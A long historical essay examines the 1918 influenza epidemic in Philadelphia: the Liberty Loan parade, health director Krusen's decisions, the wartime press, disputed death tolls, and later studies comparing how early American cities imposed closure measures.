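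On 21 September the Board of Health began requiring doctors to report influenza cases, and the navy yard reported another 126 that day. On 23 September the *Inquirer* ran the headline "Spanish Influenza Epidemic Waning" on page 22. The next day it reported that Camp Dix was in quarantine after 11 deaths. On 26 September it reported an outbreak at a shipyard in Bristol, up the river, and on 27 September its headline was "Spanish Influenza Invades Shipyards". A regular reader could have concluded either that the epidemic was ending or that it was spreading from the camps into the war factories.

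#### How many people were ill?

Accounts differ on how far the epidemic had spread by the eve of the parade. The Influenza Encyclopedia reports only a few dozen civilian cases, with most of the disease confined to the navy yard. *100 years ago, 'Spanish flu' shut down Philadelphia* (2018), an article on the local news site PhillyVoice, gives 525 cases and 70 deaths by then. Stetler gives a total of 1,200 cases for a week earlier.

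The lower figures are hard to believe. If 70 of 525 patients had died, the death rate would have been more than one in eight, far higher than almost anyone found elsewhere. At a severe death rate of one in twenty, 70 deaths would mean 1,400 cases. The true number was probably higher, because people who had just caught the disease had not had time to die of it. Doctors had been reporting cases for only a week, and many patients never saw a doctor. Krusen probably did not know how far influenza had spread, but he had good reason to suspect that his figures were too low.

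### Why the parade went ahead

The parade opened the drive for the Fourth Liberty Loan, and towns across the country held their own parades on the same day. PhillyVoice reports that Philadelphia had to raise $259 million. The organisers also wanted to raise morale, and a city that cancelled its parade risked looking less patriotic than its neighbours. Opposing the event in public may have seemed dangerous, because the Sedition Act punished anyone who obstructed the sale of bonds. We can only guess whether any Philadelphia doctor kept quiet for that reason.

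Stetler blames confusion at City Hall. She writes that police arrested the mayor, Thomas B. Smith, in early September on a charge of conspiracy to murder, and that he spent his time with his lawyer, leaving nobody in control. Her source for the arrest is Barry's book. But Smith was still active in public life. He reviewed the parade alongside the governor and within days gave Krusen a $100,000 emergency fund. His legal troubles may have distracted him, but they do not explain why he could not have cancelled a parade he attended.

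In his book, Barry assumes that Krusen could have cancelled the parade on his own authority, but the Influenza Encyclopedia states that only the mayor had that power. In *A Lost History*, a survey of writing on the epidemic in Pennsylvania, Higgins (2018) adds that the mayor could dismiss the health director for any reason or none. He thinks Mayor Smith would almost certainly have fired Krusen if he had tried to stop the city's great display of patriotism.

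This defends Krusen better against the charge that he failed to issue an order than against the charge that he failed to speak. He could have advised the mayor to postpone the parade, or told people with coughs to stay at home that day. His department was already advising residents to avoid crowds, as the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Influenza (“Spanish Flu” Pandemic, 1918-19)* points out, but it accepted the largest crowd of the year with almost no resistance. The Army had already shown that even war business could be put off. Another Smithsonian Magazine article reports that Krusen knew the Army had cancelled its draft call two days before the parade because influenza had overwhelmed its camps, including nearby Camp Dix.

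### The parade

The *Inquirer* reported on 30 September that 200,000 Philadelphians had watched the parade. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, traced the usual crowd figure to this article and found no better figure. PhillyVoice writes that the organisers had expected about 10,000. Full Fact also notes that the city had no quarantine in place, contrary to a popular story that it lifted one to hold the parade.

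About 12,000 people marched down Broad Street, among them soldiers, factory workers and Red Cross nurses. Workers built an aeroplane on a moving float, and boys climbed over a new British tank. Bombers circled overhead for an hour while hidden anti-aircraft guns fired shells set to burst safely beneath them. The marchers stopped for bayonet drills and short speeches. Many spectators then went to singalongs and saloons, so some of the infections blamed on the parade may have happened indoors after it ended.

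That afternoon, a front-page story in the *Evening Bulletin* began, "This is a great day in Philadelphia." On page 8, the paper reported the death from influenza of Thomas Harlacker, a 30-year-old policeman, and 118 new cases in 24 hours. Krusen warned in the article that if people were careless, thousands of cases might develop and "the epidemic may get beyond control". The passages PhillyVoice quotes from the article do not mention the parade.

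This article contains evidence against both sides of the argument about Krusen. He was no longer telling everybody that there was nothing to worry about, and a major newspaper printed his warning in wartime. But the article shows that Krusen saw the danger on the day he let the parade go ahead. Most people along Broad Street could not have read the warning in time because it appeared in an evening newspaper.

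### Five days to the closures

There was little sense of urgency over the next two days. PhillyVoice (2018), in a day-by-day digest of the local newspapers, found only 39 new cases reported over the weekend. On Monday 30 September, doctors hoped that mild weather would end the epidemic. At an emergency conference at City Hall, Krusen said the hospitals were "crowded to the doors", but officials decided only to send out a circular on prevention and treatment.

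On Tuesday the *Inquirer* ran the headline "Epidemic Slows Up, Deaths Increase" and reported that the local naval commander thought the worst had passed. The Influenza Encyclopedia describes this article as if it had appeared before the parade, but its own notes date it to 1 October. The mistake makes the headline look like one of the reassurances that brought people out to Broad Street.

The city recorded 635 new civilian cases that Tuesday. An *Evening Bulletin* editorial warned that the disease was "by no means to be trifled with". The next day's reports included 143 deaths and about 4,000 sick schoolchildren. State senator Edwin Vare said conditions in South Philadelphia were the worst he could remember.

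| Date | New cases reported | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | 118 | Not given |
| 29 September | 39 over the weekend | Not given |
| 1 October | 635 | Not given |
| 2 October | 658 | 143 |
| 3 October | 636 | 139 |
| 4 October | 788 | 171 |
| 5 October | 1,480 | 254 |

The table's figures come from PhillyVoice's digest, except the death figure for 4 October, which comes from The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Flu of 1918*. The Gazette lists the 788 cases and 171 deaths under 6 October, probably because newspapers printed the figures a day or two late.

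On Thursday 3 October the city closed its schools, churches and theatres. One Presbyterian leader complained that the Board of Health was treating saloons better than churches, but by the end of the day the state's acting health commissioner, Franklin Royer, had closed saloons, dance halls and poolrooms throughout Pennsylvania. Funerals had to be private. The bond drive's organisers called off a large meeting planned for the following week and told former President William Howard Taft not to come.

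Health officials could stop patriotic gatherings five days after the parade. By then more than a hundred people were dying every day and the state was acting too, so Krusen ran much less risk of losing his job. On 4 October he used the language of the war to give medical advice, saying that people should keep fighting the Huns, but "in fighting influenza it is best to surrender at once" and go to bed.

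The bond drive carried on without crowds. Nearly 200 of the Four-Minute Men, volunteers who gave short patriotic speeches, drove slowly through the neighbourhoods with megaphones and cowbells. A newspaper advertisement of 7 October admitted that influenza had "broken down our plan of campaign" and asked readers to buy bonds at a bank without waiting for a salesman. Stetler writes that the city met its pledge by raising $72 million, while the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia gives the total as $600 million. Neither sum is easy to reconcile with a quota of $259 million, and the larger one may include sales outside the city. If the city did meet its target, it did so with public meetings banned for most of the drive. The organisers could not have known in September that this was possible, though the parade may have helped by persuading people to subscribe early.

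### What the newspapers made of it

Editors argued openly about the closures. On 5 October the *Inquirer* asked whether the authorities were trying to "scare everybody to death" and told readers to talk about cheerful things. The *Evening Bulletin* defended the orders the same day, explaining that crowds spread influenza and that the epidemic might last for months.

The *Inquirer* kept up its campaign on 6 October with the headline *Influenza Increase Due To Late Reports* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 1918) on page 13. Two days later an editorial called the panic senseless and claimed that 99 per cent of those who stayed calm would escape. It drew on doctors such as John Croskey, president of the West Philadelphia Medical Association, who had begun an "anti-scare" campaign and put the death rate at less than half of one per cent of patients. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia estimates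 that at least half a million residents caught influenza over six months and more than 16,000 died. That would put the death rate at about 3 per cent, at least six times Croskey's.

Page numbers are some evidence of the two papers' priorities. The Influenza Encyclopedia's notes cite front-page *Evening Bulletin* reports from 2, 4, 5 and 15 October. The *Inquirer* put the closures on its front page on 4 October, but its later reports mostly appeared on pages 10 to 22. The Pennsylvania Gazette describes the same difference and connects it to the *Inquirer*'s advice not to discuss the disease. This looks like self-censorship, though the editors were open about their reasons.

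Even so, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (1918) published the figures. Its 8 October article reported Krusen's opinion that the epidemic had peaked, along with 5,561 new cases in 48 hours. Thomas Jefferson University's *Philadelphia 1918* includes a similar statement among the reassurances that Krusen repeated as deaths rose.

His forecast was more accurate than it sounds. In the figures Stetler gives, new cases peaked at 4,166 on 9 October and fell to 2,990 by 15 October. Deaths kept rising because they followed infections by a week or more. The statement was still poor guidance for families, since most of the deaths were yet to come.

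Barry makes a similar timing error in his argument against the press. In *Smithsonian Magazine* he quotes an *Inquirer* headline, "Scientific Nursing Halting Epidemic", and then writes that Krusen "finally and belatedly" closed the schools. The headline appeared on 15 October, twelve days after the closures. New cases were falling by then, so the *Inquirer* was right that the epidemic was slowing, but it was wrong to credit nursing, because the city had far too few nurses.

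### Counting the dead

The city's only morgue had room for 36 bodies and soon held about 500. Families kept their dead at home for days because they could not find an undertaker, and students from a Catholic seminary dug mass graves. Officials temporarily allowed burials without a death certificate, which is one reason nobody can give an exact death toll.

Higgins counts more than 1,100 influenza deaths in the week after the parade, about 3,000 in the second week and well over 4,000 in the third. PhillyVoice gives nearly 700 for the first week. The difference probably comes from late reports or starting the week on a different day.

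On 19 October the *Evening Bulletin* reported 5,270 deaths in seven days, 4,596 of them from influenza, and 10,301 deaths over three weeks. The three-week total is higher than the sum of Higgins's weekly figures, but it probably includes every cause of death. About 485 Philadelphians died in a normal week. Subtracting three normal weeks of deaths from 10,301 leaves about 8,850, which is close to Higgins's sum if his third weekly figure is the *Bulletin*'s 4,596.

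Full Fact examined a claim that 4,500 people died within days of the parade. The *Bulletin*'s figure may also explain this claim, since 4,500 is roughly the toll for the third week alone.

Totals for the whole epidemic differ mainly because they cover different periods:

| Figure | Source | What it probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 11,000 | A medical library, cited by Full Fact | October 1918 |
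| About 12,000 | Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia | Late September to early November |
| 748 per 100,000 residents, or about 12,700 | Influenza Encyclopedia | Excess mortality from mid-September to late February |
| More than 16,000 | Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia | Six months |

The third figure is based on an assumed population of 1.7 million. It is lower than the six-month total because excess mortality excludes the deaths expected in an ordinary autumn and winter. Stetler quotes a newspaper count of 11,811 deaths from 30 September to the end of October, with "an additional" 3,087 from pneumonia. If the pneumonia deaths were part of the 11,811, the count would agree with the others. The Pennsylvania State Archives' *1918 Influenza Epidemic Records* gives 12,191 deaths by spring 1919, but that number fits the autumn wave better.

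The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia also gives a death rate of 407 per 100,000, or about 7,000 deaths in the city, which contradicts its total of 12,000 in five weeks. The rate may leave out deaths that doctors recorded as pneumonia.

The highest daily death toll is also uncertain. Barry and others give 759 deaths on 10 October, but the *Inquirer* reported a daily high of 711 at the end of the month.

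Stetler writes that fatalities in Pennsylvania exceeded 198,000 by the end of 1918. Writing in 2018, Higgins put the state's influenza deaths at more than 60,000, and in 2019 at no fewer than 67,000 from September to March. Stetler's number cannot be the influenza toll, because it would be almost a third of all influenza deaths in the United States. It is probably the number of Pennsylvanians who died of any cause that year. Subtracting 67,000 leaves 131,000, a believable number of deaths from other causes in a state of nearly nine million people.

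### Did doctors ask Krusen to cancel?

The claim that doctors urged Krusen to cancel the parade comes from Barry. His article in Smithsonian Magazine says they warned that the crowd would spread the disease, and in 2018 he told PhillyVoice that "multiple letters from physicians" had demanded the cancellation. He names no doctor and gives no date in either place. The Week's *A parade that killed thousands?* quotes one unnamed doctor, who called the event "a ready-made inflammable mass for conflagration". Such a distinctive phrase probably comes from a real letter or speech, but without a name and date nobody can tell whether Krusen received it before the parade.

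Other historians leave these doctors out. Alfred Crosby's 1976 history, which relied mainly on newspapers, was the standard account before Barry's. According to Higgins, Crosby thought the city's response was too weak but blamed the scale of the disaster mostly on wartime crowding and Philadelphia's closeness to Boston. Stetler and the Influenza Encyclopedia also relied largely on newspapers, and neither mentions a demand to cancel the parade.

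Their omission proves little, however. If editors refused to print the doctors' warnings, as Barry also claims, historians would not find them in the newspapers. A copy in a doctor's papers would settle the matter, as would a letter published after the parade that mentioned an earlier warning. Some doctors probably objected, since the health department was advising people to avoid crowds. The evidence does not show how many did, or what Krusen told them.

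### Did editors refuse the letters?

In the same article, Barry writes that the doctors persuaded reporters to write about the danger, but that editors would not run the stories or print the doctors' letters. He does not name a newspaper, and Philadelphia had several competing ones. Proving the charge would take a rejected letter, an editor's reply or a reporter's account.

The editors printed some of the bad news. In the ten days before the parade they reported the number of sick sailors, the first deaths, the quarantine at Camp Dix and the spread to the shipyards. This contradicts Barry's statement that newspapers assured readers every day that influenza posed no danger. On the day of the parade, the *Evening Bulletin* printed Krusen's warning that the epidemic might get out of control.

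An editor could print all of this and still refuse a letter that attacked the parade. A doctor telling people to stay away from Broad Street would have threatened the bond drive in a way that news of sick sailors did not. The *Bulletin* put the celebration on page 1 and the epidemic on page 8, which fits the idea that its editors avoided connecting the two. Nothing in the evidence suggests that a government censor was involved, so if Barry is right, the editors censored themselves.

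### Did the parade cause the disaster?

Many accounts rely on timing to link the parade to the spread of influenza. Symptoms usually appear one to three days after infection, and the city reported 635 new cases three days after the parade. Higgins defends Krusen but writes that Philadelphia's epidemic at first looked like those in other large cities, and that the parade was the reason deaths then rose faster there than anywhere else in the country. These views are consistent, since the parade could have been deadly even if Krusen had no power to stop it.

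The case figures are too poor to settle the question. Doctors had only just begun reporting, and the weekend figure of 39 was probably low because offices kept short hours. Some of the 635 cases reported on Tuesday may have begun days earlier. The count barely changed for the next two days, then more than doubled between 3 and 5 October.

Deaths are a better guide because they were harder to miss. The city reported 143 on 2 October, four days after the parade. A few victims may have caught the disease on Broad Street and died that quickly, but most people who died of influenza took longer. A rough calculation gives an idea of how many people must have been infected already:

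people infected on one day = deaths about a week later × number of patients for each death

Suppose patients died a week after infection on average, and one in thirty died, roughly the rate implied by half a million cases and 16,000 deaths. Then 143 deaths on 2 October would mean that about 4,290 people caught influenza on a single day around 25 September, three days before the parade. The true number could easily be half or double this, but even 2,000 new infections a day would have been a huge epidemic missing from the official figures.

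Krusen's remark that the hospitals were "crowded to the doors" supports the same conclusion. He made it on 30 September, only two days after the parade, when few people infected there could yet have needed a hospital bed.

The parade did not start the epidemic, which was already growing fast, and many of the deaths in the first week of October would have happened without it. It could have added a great many infections, and the resulting deaths would have come in the second and third weeks of the month, when the toll was highest. Nobody has measured how many deaths it caused. Even Barry told PhillyVoice that "a lot of these people would have gotten sick anyway", and he called the parade one in a series of decisions that added to the deaths.

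Other conditions in the city made the epidemic worse. War industries had drawn about 300,000 extra workers to Philadelphia, many of whom lived in crowded rooms. More than a quarter of the city's doctors and a larger share of its nurses were away on war service. According to Higgins, Pittsburgh had an even higher death rate than Philadelphia, though its epidemic was spread over seven months.

The simpler story has hurt Krusen's reputation. Barry's book describes him as a decent man with no real understanding of public health, though Higgins objects that Barry barely examined his career. The Influenza Encyclopedia calls him a "Pollyanna", a foolish optimist, but "not a liar". That judgment is reasonable for mid-September, when the laboratory evidence and the naval officers seemed to support him. It does not excuse his conduct on 28 September, when he warned that carelessness could let the epidemic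 get out of control but still did not ask people to stay away from the parade.

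## What delay cost: studies comparing American cities

When Philadelphia closed its schools, churches and theatres on 3 October 1918, more than a hundred people a day were already dying there. Dozens of other American cities closed the same kinds of places at different stages of their own epidemics, and since 2007 researchers have compared the cities to estimate the harm done by waiting.

Until then the evidence on closure measures was discouraging. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures*, a 2006 review, describes how officials in Lomé, in British-occupied Togo, isolated patients, stopped traffic and banned meetings. Influenza was still well established there by October. Edmonton in Canada closed its schools, churches and theatres without obvious effect. The review also cites an American report which concluded that such closures had not demonstrably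 worked in cities. Measures can reduce an epidemic without stopping it, but the reviewers knew of no research that could detect a partial effect.

### Three studies from 2007

Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007), in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*, compared 17 cities by how early in the epidemic they introduced several measures together. Cities that did so early had peak death rates about 50 per cent lower than the others. Their total excess mortality was only about 20 per cent lower, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

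Bootsma and Ferguson (2007), in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, used a mathematical model of the disease's spread in 16 cities. They found that measures were most effective in San Francisco, St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City, where they cut transmission by up to 30 to 50 per cent. They estimated a smaller reduction in deaths, of 10 to 30 per cent, according to a later review, *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics*. One likely reason is that measures slow an epidemic only while they last. San Francisco and Kansas City both had a second peak and more deaths per head overall than the average large city.

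The largest of the three studies covered 43 cities with about 23 million people. Markel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, collected weekly deaths from 8 September 1918 to 22 February 1919. They searched at least two daily newspapers for each city, along with health department reports, for the dates when three kinds of measure began and ended: school closures, bans on public gatherings, and compulsory isolation or quarantine. They then calculated how quickly each city had reacted:

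response time = date of the first measure − date when excess deaths first passed twice the normal death rate

Both rates include only deaths from influenza and pneumonia. A response time of 8 means officials acted eight days after deaths began rising sharply, and a negative number means they acted before the rise.

The 43 cities had 115,340 excess deaths, or 500 for every 100,000 people. The median total was 451 per 100,000 in the half of the cities that acted faster, 22 per cent lower than the 580 in the slower half. The median first peak was also 46 per cent lower in the faster half. These results are close to those of Hatchett and his co-authors, but the two studies shared many cities, so neither independently confirms the other.

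Speed explains only part of the variation in death rates. Markel and colleagues ranked the cities by response time and by total deaths, and found a correlation of 0.37 between the rankings, which means that one accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in the other. Grand Rapids, Michigan, waited 17 days and had the lowest total, 211 deaths per 100,000. St. Paul waited 35 days, longer than any other city, yet its total of 413 was below average. Minneapolis, across the Mississippi, acted after six days and lost 267 per 100,000.

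### Philadelphia and St. Louis

The best-known comparison is between Philadelphia and St. Louis. These are the figures that Markel and colleagues give:

| | Philadelphia | St. Louis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated first case | 27 August | 23 September |
| Excess deaths pass twice the normal rate | 25 September | 7 October |
| First closure measure | 3 October | 8 October |
| Response time | 8 days | 1 day |
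| Total days of measures | 51 | 143 |
| First weekly peak, excess deaths per 100,000 | 249.7 | 30.0 |
| Total excess deaths per 100,000 | 748.4 | 358.0 |

St. Louis closed five days later than Philadelphia but earlier in its own epidemic. By the time Philadelphia acted, its weekly excess death rate had reached about 37 per 100,000, higher than St. Louis's rate at its first peak.

Philadelphia's peak death rate was more than eight times as high as St. Louis's, but its total death rate was only about twice as high. St. Louis had a second peak later, which the table's peak figure leaves out. If Philadelphia, with 1.7 million people, had had St. Louis's total death rate, about 6,600 fewer people would have died. A week's delay may not explain all of that difference, because St. Louis also kept its measures much longer. In the table, a day with two measures in force counts as two days, so St.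 Louis's 143 days amount to about ten weeks each of school closures and gathering bans.

Philadelphia and St. Louis faced different choices, although some accounts contrast the Liberty Loan parade that Philadelphia held on 28 September with one that St. Louis cancelled. According to the Influenza Encyclopedia, doctors in St. Louis identified the city's supposed first cases on 5 October, a week after Philadelphia's parade. By the next day there were about fifty, and the health commissioner, Max Starkloff, asked for the coming Liberty Loan drive to be cancelled. Markel and colleagues date the first case earlier, perhaps because their method also allows them to count back ten days from the first recorded death. Starkloff moved quickly, but he knew of no civilian epidemic in his city on the day of Philadelphia's parade, when Krusen already had hundreds of sick sailors and a growing number of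 sick residents.

Towns across the country held bond parades that same day, yet of the 43 cities only Pittsburgh had a higher total death rate than Philadelphia, so a parade alone was not enough to cause a disaster on that scale. The danger depended on how many people in the crowd were already infected. Markel and colleagues could not measure the effect of parades, because they counted a gathering ban as being in force even where officials allowed outdoor events such as bond parades.

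### What two weeks can do

Early in an epidemic, infections grow by doubling, so a short delay can matter a great deal. If nothing slows the spread, the effect of waiting is:

number of times larger = 2^(days of delay ÷ days needed to double)

In the autumn of 1918 the epidemic in American cities doubled about every three days. Two weeks contain 14 ÷ 3, or about 4.7, such periods, and 2 to the power of 4.7 is roughly 25. A city that waited two weeks would therefore face an outbreak about 25 times as large. The answer depends heavily on the doubling time:

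| Days needed to double | Size after a 14-day delay |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128 times |
| 3 | 25 times |
| 4 | 11 times |
| 5 | 7 times |
| 7 | 4 times |

On 19 September, two weeks before Philadelphia's closures, the *Inquirer* ran the headline "Krusen Not Alarmed". If infections doubled every three days, they would have tripled in the five days between the parade and the closures. At that rate, the seven-day difference between Philadelphia's and St. Louis's response times would mean an outbreak about five times as large when officials acted.

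The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that people don't become more careful as their neighbours fall ill. It gives the size of the outbreak on the day a city acts. Final deaths do not grow in the same proportion, because an epidemic slows as fewer people are left to infect.

In a simple model, each patient infects two others when nobody is immune, which is the low end of one estimate for 1918 that *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics* cites. Once half the population has had the disease, each patient infects only one other person on average, and new infections begin to fall. But so many people are ill by then that the disease keeps spreading until about 80 per cent have caught it. Epidemiologists call the excess over 50 per cent overshoot. A city that slowed the spread at the right time could in theory stop near 50 per cent and avoid more than a third of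 all infections. Real infection rates in 1918 were well below 80 per cent, partly because some people probably had immunity already, so the example only illustrates the mechanism.

It helps explain why the studies found a large effect on the peak and a smaller one on the total. It also shows how the disease could return if officials stopped the epidemic early and reopened the city while most people were still vulnerable.

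### Did the measures cause the difference?

Officials closed theatres because deaths were rising and reopened them when deaths fell, so in a simple comparison, the epidemic's effect on policy can look like policy's effect on the epidemic. Bootsma and Ferguson admitted that, for this reason, "causality will never be proven."

Markel and colleagues responded by pointing to the cities that had two peaks in deaths. None of these cities had its second peak while the first set of measures was still in force, and deaths typically rose after officials lifted the measures. This suggests that lifting the measures caused the rise, but officials usually reopened only after deaths had fallen, so any later rise would have followed reopening whether or not reopening caused it.

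In *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020), the economist Robert Barro used geography to try to separate cause from effect in 45 cities. The autumn wave broke out around Boston, so cities further away had more time to prepare, and they generally kept measures in force for longer. A city's death rate could affect how long it kept measures in force, but not its distance from Boston. Barro therefore used distance, together with whether a city had a powerful mayor, to predict how many days of measures each city would have, and compared those predictions with deaths.

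Barro found that measures clearly flattened the peak. In a typical city the worst week was 4.6 times as deadly as the average week. About 47 extra days of measures, counted as in the table of the two cities, reduced that ratio by 1.1. They lowered the total death rate by only 0.04 percentage points from an average of 0.52 per cent, an effect he could not distinguish from zero.

Barro's result disagrees with the earlier studies less than it seems to. Its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, implies a plausible range from a 23 per cent fall in total deaths to a 6 per cent rise. That range includes the 20 per cent reduction found by Hatchett and his co-authors, although they compared early with late action, while Barro mainly measured how long action lasted.

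Barro offers two explanations for the measures' weak effect on total deaths. Cities may have reopened too soon, since school closures and gathering bans each lasted only 36 days on average. Or the measures may have postponed deaths without preventing them. He supports the first explanation with the example of Australia, which kept the disease out during 1918 with a strict quarantine on ships. Influenza arrived in 1919, but the country's death rate for 1918 to 1920 was still only 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent in New Zealand and an average of 1.4 per cent across 48 countries.

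#### Later estimates

Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, found a stronger effect by looking at cities that both acted quickly and reopened slowly. Of their 46 cities, 18 did both. These cities acted on average a day and a half after deaths took off, and the rest after 12 days. Their peak death rates were about 50 per cent lower and their total excess mortality 24 to 34 per cent lower. The result held after adjustment for how far west a city lay, its density, poverty, air pollution and war production. Correia, Luck and Verner also found that business suffered about as much in cities with lenient rules as in those with strict ones.

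In *Public Health Interventions and Mortality during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, Buckles, Coleman and Price compared cities within the same state, rather than cities as different as Boston and Seattle. They used a computer to read death certificates from Ohio and Massachusetts. Of the 39 cities in those states with more than 25,000 people, four took no public health measures that autumn. The researchers compared each of the four with a weighted average of other cities in its state, chosen to match its population and its death rate from January to August. The peak death rate was higher than in the matched cities by 126 per cent in Waltham, 107 per cent in Fitchburg, 97 per cent in Pittsfield and 19 per cent in Hamilton.

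Death rates in Waltham and Pittsfield stayed at or slightly above those of their matched cities for 90 days, so the two cities did not make up the difference later. The cities matched with Fitchburg and Hamilton, however, later had some of the deaths they had at first avoided. Evidence from four small cities is limited, but it suggests that both of Barro's explanations could be right in different places.

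In *The medium term impact of non pharmaceutical interventions* (2021), Chapelle followed large cities for longer than the usual 24 weeks and compared how death rates changed in those with stricter and looser measures. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1918, but afterwards the cities that had acted faster and more aggressively had relatively higher mortality. One possible reason is that people who escaped infection in 1918 remained vulnerable to later outbreaks, or were frail and died of something else a few years later. If so, the earlier studies overstate the number of lives saved in the long run, though the people who died later still gained some years.

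### The dispute over New York

Markel and colleagues recorded New York as the fastest city to respond. By their count, it began isolating patients and quarantining their contacts 11 days before deaths began to rise sharply, and it ended with 452 excess deaths per 100,000, the lowest rate on the eastern seaboard. The historian John M. Barry accepted in *The Great Influenza* that there was a quarantine, but he changed his mind after looking at the city's records.

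In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007), Barry traced the evidence for an influenza quarantine in New York City to a single source, health commissioner Royal Copeland. The *New York Times* had quoted Copeland without any independent reporting, and a medical journal had based a news item on his published remarks. The health department's reports recorded even the number of laboratory flasks staff washed, but Barry found no mention of an influenza quarantine in them. Copeland's deputy, Louis Harris, who would have run the quarantine, did not mention one when he listed the city's measures in a speech to local doctors. Barry suspects that Copeland exaggerated to keep up wartime morale and because Jersey City had just announced its own quarantine.

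Markel's team replied in *A Commentary on the JAMA Study's Interpretation of the Influenza Experiences*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They cited the minutes of 17 September, when the Board of Health made influenza a reportable disease. The city's sanitary code required doctors to isolate patients with reportable diseases and quarantine people who might have caught them. The department reminded doctors of this duty the next day, and some doctors put up homemade quarantine notices.

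The minutes and the code show, independently of what Copeland told reporters, that a quarantine rule existed. They do not show how widely it was enforced once thousands of people were falling ill, and Markel's team accept that nobody can measure compliance precisely in any of the 43 cities. Barry's evidence of weak enforcement is therefore more convincing than his claim that Copeland lied. He identifies a motive for Copeland to lie but cites no private admission.

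Barry also challenged the date for Chicago. Markel and colleagues had counted a state ban on public funerals on 26 September as the start of the city's gathering bans, although theatres stayed open until mid-October. When the team used the isolation order of 1 October instead, Chicago's response time changed from two days early to three days late, but their overall results barely changed. Barro's main results also changed little when he assumed that New York had no quarantine. Barry himself wrote that the errors do not disprove the idea that closure measures worked.

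These checks deal with two cities. The researchers also relied heavily on newspapers for the other 41, where officials had the same reasons to sound in control. If an official announced a measure but did not enforce it, the data would show his city acting sooner than it did. The unenforced measure would then appear to have failed if the city had many deaths, or to have worked if it had few, as New York did compared with its neighbours.

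### Learning from Boston

The cities counted as fast to respond were largely those that the disease had reached late. By Markel and colleagues' dates, 29 of the 43 cities took their first measure between 3 and 12 October, whatever stage their epidemic had reached. Providence and Cincinnati both acted on 6 October, which was 19 days after deaths took off in Providence but only two days after they did so in Cincinnati.

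Correia and colleagues argue that cities hit later benefited from information about those hit first, and they found officials and editors who said so. Omaha's health commissioner, explaining a ban on gatherings in early October, said conditions were much worse in the east and that he would "rather be blamed for being over cautious than be responsible for a single death". The mayor of Cincinnati said, "We are doing what other cities should have done". The *Seattle Star* told readers not to grumble about closed cinemas, because influenza had killed thousands in Boston.

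When reported cases in Milwaukee began to fall, health officials warned people not to relax, because some eastern cities had mistaken a similar fall for the end of the epidemic when doctors were just too busy to report their cases. The health commissioner thought residents had obeyed the rules partly because reports from other cities had prepared them. Milwaukee had 292 excess deaths per 100,000 people, among the lowest rates in the country.

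War production could also be a reason to heed the warning. At a meeting in San Francisco on 17 October, representatives of the US Shipping Board said that influenza had seriously hampered shipbuilding in the east and urged the city to close places of amusement. The city adopted its first closure measure the next day.

These cases are good evidence that news from the east changed decisions, but weaker evidence of how many lives it saved, because western cities may have had other advantages. The virus may have become less deadly as it spread, and people who read about Boston may have avoided crowds before anyone ordered them to. Such voluntary caution would be a benefit of the warnings, but it would complicate Barro's method, which works only if distance from Boston affected deaths mainly through official measures. Bootsma and Ferguson's model suggests that people did reduce their contacts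 when death rates were high, and Correia and colleagues found reports of falling attendance at theatres and cafes.

In CIDRAP's *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic*, one critic objected that official advice and people's behaviour often differ, and that the details of what people did in 1918 are lost. Hatchett replied that knowing whether orders or private caution reduced transmission was less important than knowing that communities could reduce it.

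Some cities delayed despite being warned. Guthrie, Holman and Klotz, professors of medicine in Pittsburgh, wrote that their city had warning from Boston's experience before influenza arrived in late September. Pittsburgh banned gatherings on 4 October, on the state's orders, but did not close its schools until 24 October. It had 807 excess deaths per 100,000, the highest rate of the 43 cities. Officials in St. Paul knew what was happening elsewhere but kept the city open into November because they believed they had the disease under control and doubted that closures worked.

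### Why the studies cannot measure censorship

Restrictions on news could have killed people through delay only if they kept officials or residents from learning something in time and so made them act later than they otherwise would have. The studies comparing cities estimate only the effects of acting late. None of them compares cities by how freely their newspapers reported the epidemic.

The Espionage and Sedition Acts applied in all 43 cities, so the wording of the law cannot explain why one city acted sooner than another, but prosecutors and editors differed from city to city. Researchers could score what each city's newspapers printed in the weeks before deaths rose sharply, then compare cities that the epidemic reached at about the same time. They would have to account for the possibility that the same local attitudes produced both cheerful newspapers and slow officials. They would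 also need a way to score a city like Philadelphia, whose newspapers openly disagreed about the closures.

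## How the epidemic was forgotten and became a lesson, 1919 to 2025

The studies comparing American cities appeared almost ninety years after the epidemic, which historians had ignored for much of that time. The epidemic's present reputation as a lesson in honest government is due in large part to Barry's *The Great Influenza*.

### Medical reports and missing histories

Doctors began writing about the epidemic at once, because they expected it to return within months. *The Re-appearing Shadow of 1918* (Phillips, 2004) traces how they and later writers interpreted the epidemic. In 1920 Britain's Ministry of Health published a survey of the pandemic's course and death toll around the world, intended as a reference for future epidemics. In 1927 Edwin Jordan, a Chicago bacteriologist, produced another survey, 512 pages long, for the American Medical Association. Officials made no lasting attempt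 to hide the scale of the disaster after the war.

Historians, however, wrote little about the epidemic. In 1924 the publishers of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* brought out a history of the century so far that did not mention influenza. The Carnegie Endowment's economic and social history of the war had one brief chapter on the epidemic in its 208 volumes. In 1931 the British official history gave the army's influenza figures and added that otherwise "little need be said about this disease".

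The simplest explanation for why the epidemic was forgotten is that the war overshadowed it. Phillips adds that it passed quickly, killed few famous people and was hard to take seriously as a catastrophe because everybody had had influenza at some time. Historians of the time wrote mostly about politics. Medical historians preferred to write about medicine's successes, and it had failed against influenza. The highest death rates were also outside Europe and North America, whose universities decided what counted as history.

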